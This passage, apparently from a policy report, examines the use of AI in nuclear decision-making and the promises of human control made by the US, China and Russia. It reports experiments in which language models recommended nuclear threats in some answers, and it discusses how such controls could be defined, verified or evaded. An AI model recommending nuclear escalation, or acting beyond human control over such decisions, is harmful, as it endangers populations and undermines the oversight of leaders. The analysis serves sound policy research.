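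Another objection is that an AI adviser wouldn't make the decision. Payne's models commanded their countries, a role that no nuclear power has proposed for AI. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. A reckless recommendation would still need a leader's approval, and most leaders have advisers who would object to it.

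Armed forces do plan to use language models as advisers, as with the Chinese assistant for amphibious landings. Jensen and colleagues tested models in an advisory role, and the models recommended nuclear threats in about 8 to 22 per cent of answers. A leader could reject every suggestion to use nuclear weapons and still accept a suggestion to threaten their use. The opponent, who wouldn't know that the idea had come from software, might then put its own forces on higher alert.

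This is a reasonable concern, and the experiments show that some models readily suggest nuclear threats. But none shows that experienced officials become more likely to make such threats after reading the suggestion, and the aversion found among Israeli personnel is a reason to think that many would resist. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to collect experts' answers to the same scenarios and examine how people and models make decisions together.

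Exercises that compare AI summaries with human ones could test how software frames a crisis, but a different exercise would be needed to test how much a direct recommendation influences people. Teams of former officials and senior officers in a simulated crisis would first write down what they believed the opponent intended and what they wanted to do. Some teams would then receive a recommendation from a model, others would receive the same words from a human staff officer, and the rest would receive no advice. The organisers would vary whether the advice was to make a nuclear threat or to phone the opponent. Comparing the teams' decisions before and after would show how much the advice had influenced them.

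Some teams should also see five answers from the same model to the same question. If teams became more cautious when the answers disagreed, armed forces would have a safeguard that takes little extra time. The most valuable participants would be retired Chinese and Russian officers, working in their own languages with models that their own armed forces might adopt.

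## Whether promises of human control can be checked

In Payne's tournament, language models commanded nuclear-armed states. China, Russia and the United States have all said publicly that people will keep that role, but they have promised much less about software that warns or advises those people. A government could secretly break its promise, or keep it and still let software influence a nuclear decision.

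### The record

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects official promises of human control. In a working paper submitted to a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording covers both the warnings and advice that reach a leader and the steps that carry out an order.

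The agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 was narrower. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" but did not mention informing or executing that decision. Mennesson and Harjani point out that this was a political declaration, not a legally binding treaty.

In comments the following month on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that human judgment has a "decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. Both Russian quotations come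 from unofficial machine translations, so their exact wording is less reliable than usual.

The missile commander Karakayev sounded more tentative in a December 2024 interview, which Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) translate in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his force had not fully studied even the AI it was introducing for routine work. Better technology would weaken that argument, but not his other one, that nuclear weapons are so powerful that they need constant human attention.

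China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This wording covers responsibility and weapons, but not AI that provides warnings or advice.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Chinese delegation presented its own concept of "human-centered" military AI. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan had endorsed a document from the previous summit, in 2024, that called for human control in nuclear decisions. The Trump administration reaffirmed the idea in May, when it told the other NPT members that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop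 for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). In Washington in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' accounts of the September meeting. The Chinese account includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". The American passages she quotes deal with the dialogue and the incident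 channel, and call AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

The broadest claim comes from a CNBC interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He also described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second description would let AI act alone in minor operations, and a person can be involved without having the final say. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global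 rules. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

### What each promise covers

The table compares the main statements with the steps of a nuclear decision.

| Statement | Warning, analysis and options | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
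| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Not covered | Humans have "ultimate responsibility" | Weapons under human control |
| Russia's NPT report, 2026 | Unclear | Humans have a "decisive role" | Unclear |
| US NPT report, May 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unclear | Covered, as a major military operation | Unclear |

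China could let software screen its missile alarms and write its response options without breaking the 2024 promise, as long as Xi made the final choice.

The American wording is stricter because it also requires a human to take part in informing the President, but an officer who read a model's summary aloud in the conference might satisfy it. Congress endorsed a narrower principle in a law for the 2025 fiscal year, which says that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in executing the President's decisions. The passage does not cover how those decisions are informed.

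These promises do not cover some of the most dangerous recent events. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near the country's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use would not have prevented the strike or given Pakistan more time.

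Su and colleagues also report that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it has no nuclear decisions to reserve for humans, but a Russian president would rely on those radars to recognise a nuclear attack.

### Control, judgment and the loop

"Human in the loop" has the most exact definition. In the Pentagon's 2012 version, an operator must select and authorise the specific targets a weapon attacks. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system doesn't need that person's approval. In a system like Perimeter, killing the crew would prevent a launch if the crew had to send the order, but would remove the last chance to stop one if the crew could only cancel it. The definition is much less helpful when an analyst uses a model to interpret an opponent's intentions,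 because the analyst isn't authorising a target.

For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than human control. An officer could exercise that judgment months in advance, by setting the rules that software will follow in a crisis. Defenders of the wording argue that nobody can control a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is true of a ballistic missile. The American position may be changing. On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026).

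"Human control" can mean almost anything from a signature to constant supervision. A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, summarised by Su and colleagues, defines it more specifically. Operators need enough information about the system and the situation, and they must be able to exercise judgment, limit the system's tasks and targets, change its objectives and switch it off. This standard would be demanding in a nuclear crisis. A president would have to know which parts of a briefing came from a model, and be able to see the reports behind them and tell staff to work without the model. The nuclear powers have not agreed on any such definition for their own command systems.

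American and Chinese specialists have struggled even to agree on a shared vocabulary. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains parallel lists by American and Chinese experts so that each side can understand what the other means. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the two sides had not finalised a common glossary. The Chinese experts had begun to explain "meaningful human control", but the term did not appear in the American list. Russia rejects the term as undefined.

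### Proposals to make control concrete

Most proposals begin by asking states for a clearer declaration. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls on the major nuclear states to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A proposal published in Breaking Defense (2025) asks Trump and Xi to extend the 2024 agreement to other nuclear powers and have officials work out how to implement and verify it.

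In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose adding rules about targets. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. These rules cover a danger that the Biden–Xi statement does not, since a program could blind a warning system without anyone having decided to use a nuclear weapon. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

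Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. The ban might have to cover any autonomous craft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because governments could otherwise evade it by calling their systems conventional. No autonomous nuclear weapon is thought to be in service, so most states would give up little by accepting a ban. Russia would be the exception if reports are right that it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

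Other proposals concern what engineers would build and test. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball's example is the "firebreak", an automatic block on AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might let a warning program alert an officer but stop the program from raising the readiness of missile units. Governments could discuss how to design firebreaks while each built its own.

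Su and colleagues want reliability testing, regular reviews and a way to shut a system down. They also want governments to look for AI failures when reviewing the safety of their nuclear forces, as the United States did in 2022. They suggest that friendly nuclear states could agree on a common method for assessing the risks, and compare this with earlier cooperation on locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

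Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project in November 2026 to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. Its researchers see an advantage in AI's commercial origins. Companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a secret military programme. For instance, two governments might each promise that any model used in nuclear staff work had passed a particular public test. Such a promise would be only as reliable as the test, and results can differ widely between tests. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in one study and nearly always did in another.

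Governments could also regulate how armed forces use AI, whatever the software. Su and colleagues point to a 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. A similar agreement might keep autonomous underwater drones away from missile submarines, or aerial drones away from nuclear command posts. Each side could partly check compliance itself, because a navy may detect a drone following its submarine without knowing the drone's code.

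Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such lines work with China. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023, and she writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A delay that long would make the line useless during a missile warning but might be acceptable for a cyber intrusion that takes investigators a week to uncover. The line would be more useful if Xi approved some factual messages in advance and let duty officers send them without asking.

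### Inspecting software

Lonergan notes that none of the AI arrangements Trump and Xi agreed to in September includes verification or enforcement. Satellites could help verify arms control agreements on missiles, because silos are large and take months to build. Software has no comparable outward sign, and a government could replace it overnight.

If China allowed American inspectors into a missile command post, they could watch an officer enter a code and confirm that the launch equipment did nothing without it. But they could not rule out that a language model had influenced the assessment behind the order unless they had access to every computer that had contributed to it, including those in distant intelligence offices. No government is likely to allow this, because it would reveal what its intelligence services know and how an enemy could attack the system.

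Technical methods could solve a small part of the problem. China might give inspectors a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short code calculated from the program's files that changes if anyone alters them. If the fingerprint still matched a year later, the inspectors would know that the program was the same, but not whether it was safe or whether officers were using a different program on another computer.

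Inspection is therefore most practical for the launch itself, where leaders already have their own reasons to keep a human in charge, and least practical for warning and advice, where AI is more likely to influence a decision.

The researchers at Perry World House think that people exaggerate how quickly AI would make an agreement obsolete, because armed forces take years to fit new technology into their training, doctrine and routines. This argument is convincing for missile warning, where a cautious government would test a system for a long time, but less so for staff work. Many of the PLA's AI requests gave contractors only three to six months, and a headquarters could replace the language model behind a familiar interface without retraining anyone.

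### Does an unverifiable promise help?

Lonergan argues that the American and Chinese measures should be judged as confidence-building, not as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, which could make an accident less likely to escalate. They can do some good even if nobody can verify every detail.

A promise may also influence people inside the government that made it. A Chinese general who proposed an automatic launch system would be contradicting Xi's public position, and Xi has removed senior officers for less visible offences against his authority. An engineer told to design a launch procedure that no longer requires an officer's approval could point to the promise and ask for written permission.

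Three governments jointly committed to human control in 2022, and by July 2026 the Arms Control Association counted seven that had made some version of the commitment, including India and Pakistan. In October 2025 Mennesson and Harjani thought further steps between China and the United States were unlikely in the short term, but about seven months later Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI in general. The Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states on putting human control into practice, and CNAS (2026) had urged Trump to move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

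Critics quoted by Su and colleagues say that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless governments add benchmarks and rules. The promise could even cause a misunderstanding. American officials might assume that human control includes missile warning, as it does in their own documents, while Chinese officials apply it only to the final decision. If Washington discovered during a crisis that software was screening China's missile alarms, it might conclude that Beijing had broken its word and was preparing to launch automatically, even though Beijing would believe it had kept its promise.

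Some governments without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. Their officials fear that requiring a human to make the decision to use nuclear weapons implies that such a decision can be acceptable. Such objections led to the removal of a sentence on nuclear decisions from a 2023 declaration on military AI for which the United States was seeking support.

Governments should respond to the danger of misunderstanding by defining the promise rather than abandoning it, because even a vague promise makes it a little harder for a government to introduce automatic launch. But a vague promise provides almost no assurance about AI used for warning and advice.

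### Conduct that would show a promise binds

A promise binds a government if it leads the government to do something it would otherwise have avoided. Xi and Putin would probably refuse to give a machine their authority even if they had promised nothing, so their refusal is weak evidence that a promise binds them. Accepting a disadvantage in order to keep the promise would be stronger evidence.

China could adopt the American phrase about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. This would restrict the use of AI in early warning, which some Chinese experts want. PLA requests for software could also name the steps that need an officer's approval. Russia could state that Perimeter has no mode that launches without a crew and describe what the crew is allowed to refuse. Such a statement would mean more than another general assurance because Moscow would lose some of the uncertainty it values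 as a deterrent.

The United States' own commitment to human control also faces a test. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, and that wrongly configured conventional software could then contribute to accidental nuclear use. Keeping the systems separate would be more expensive and less convenient. Moving away from a posture of prompt retaliation, as Kimball recommends, would be a greater sacrifice, but it would give a human decision-maker more time, and outsiders could partly observe the change.

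The incident channel could provide evidence sooner. A government that used it to report a failure of its own AI that the other side had not noticed would be accepting embarrassment to prevent a misunderstanding. If the channel carried only complaints about the other country, it would provide much weaker evidence.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish a joint text of the agreement that Bessent described, and say in both English and Chinese whether a human who is "involved" in a military decision must also be able to refuse it.
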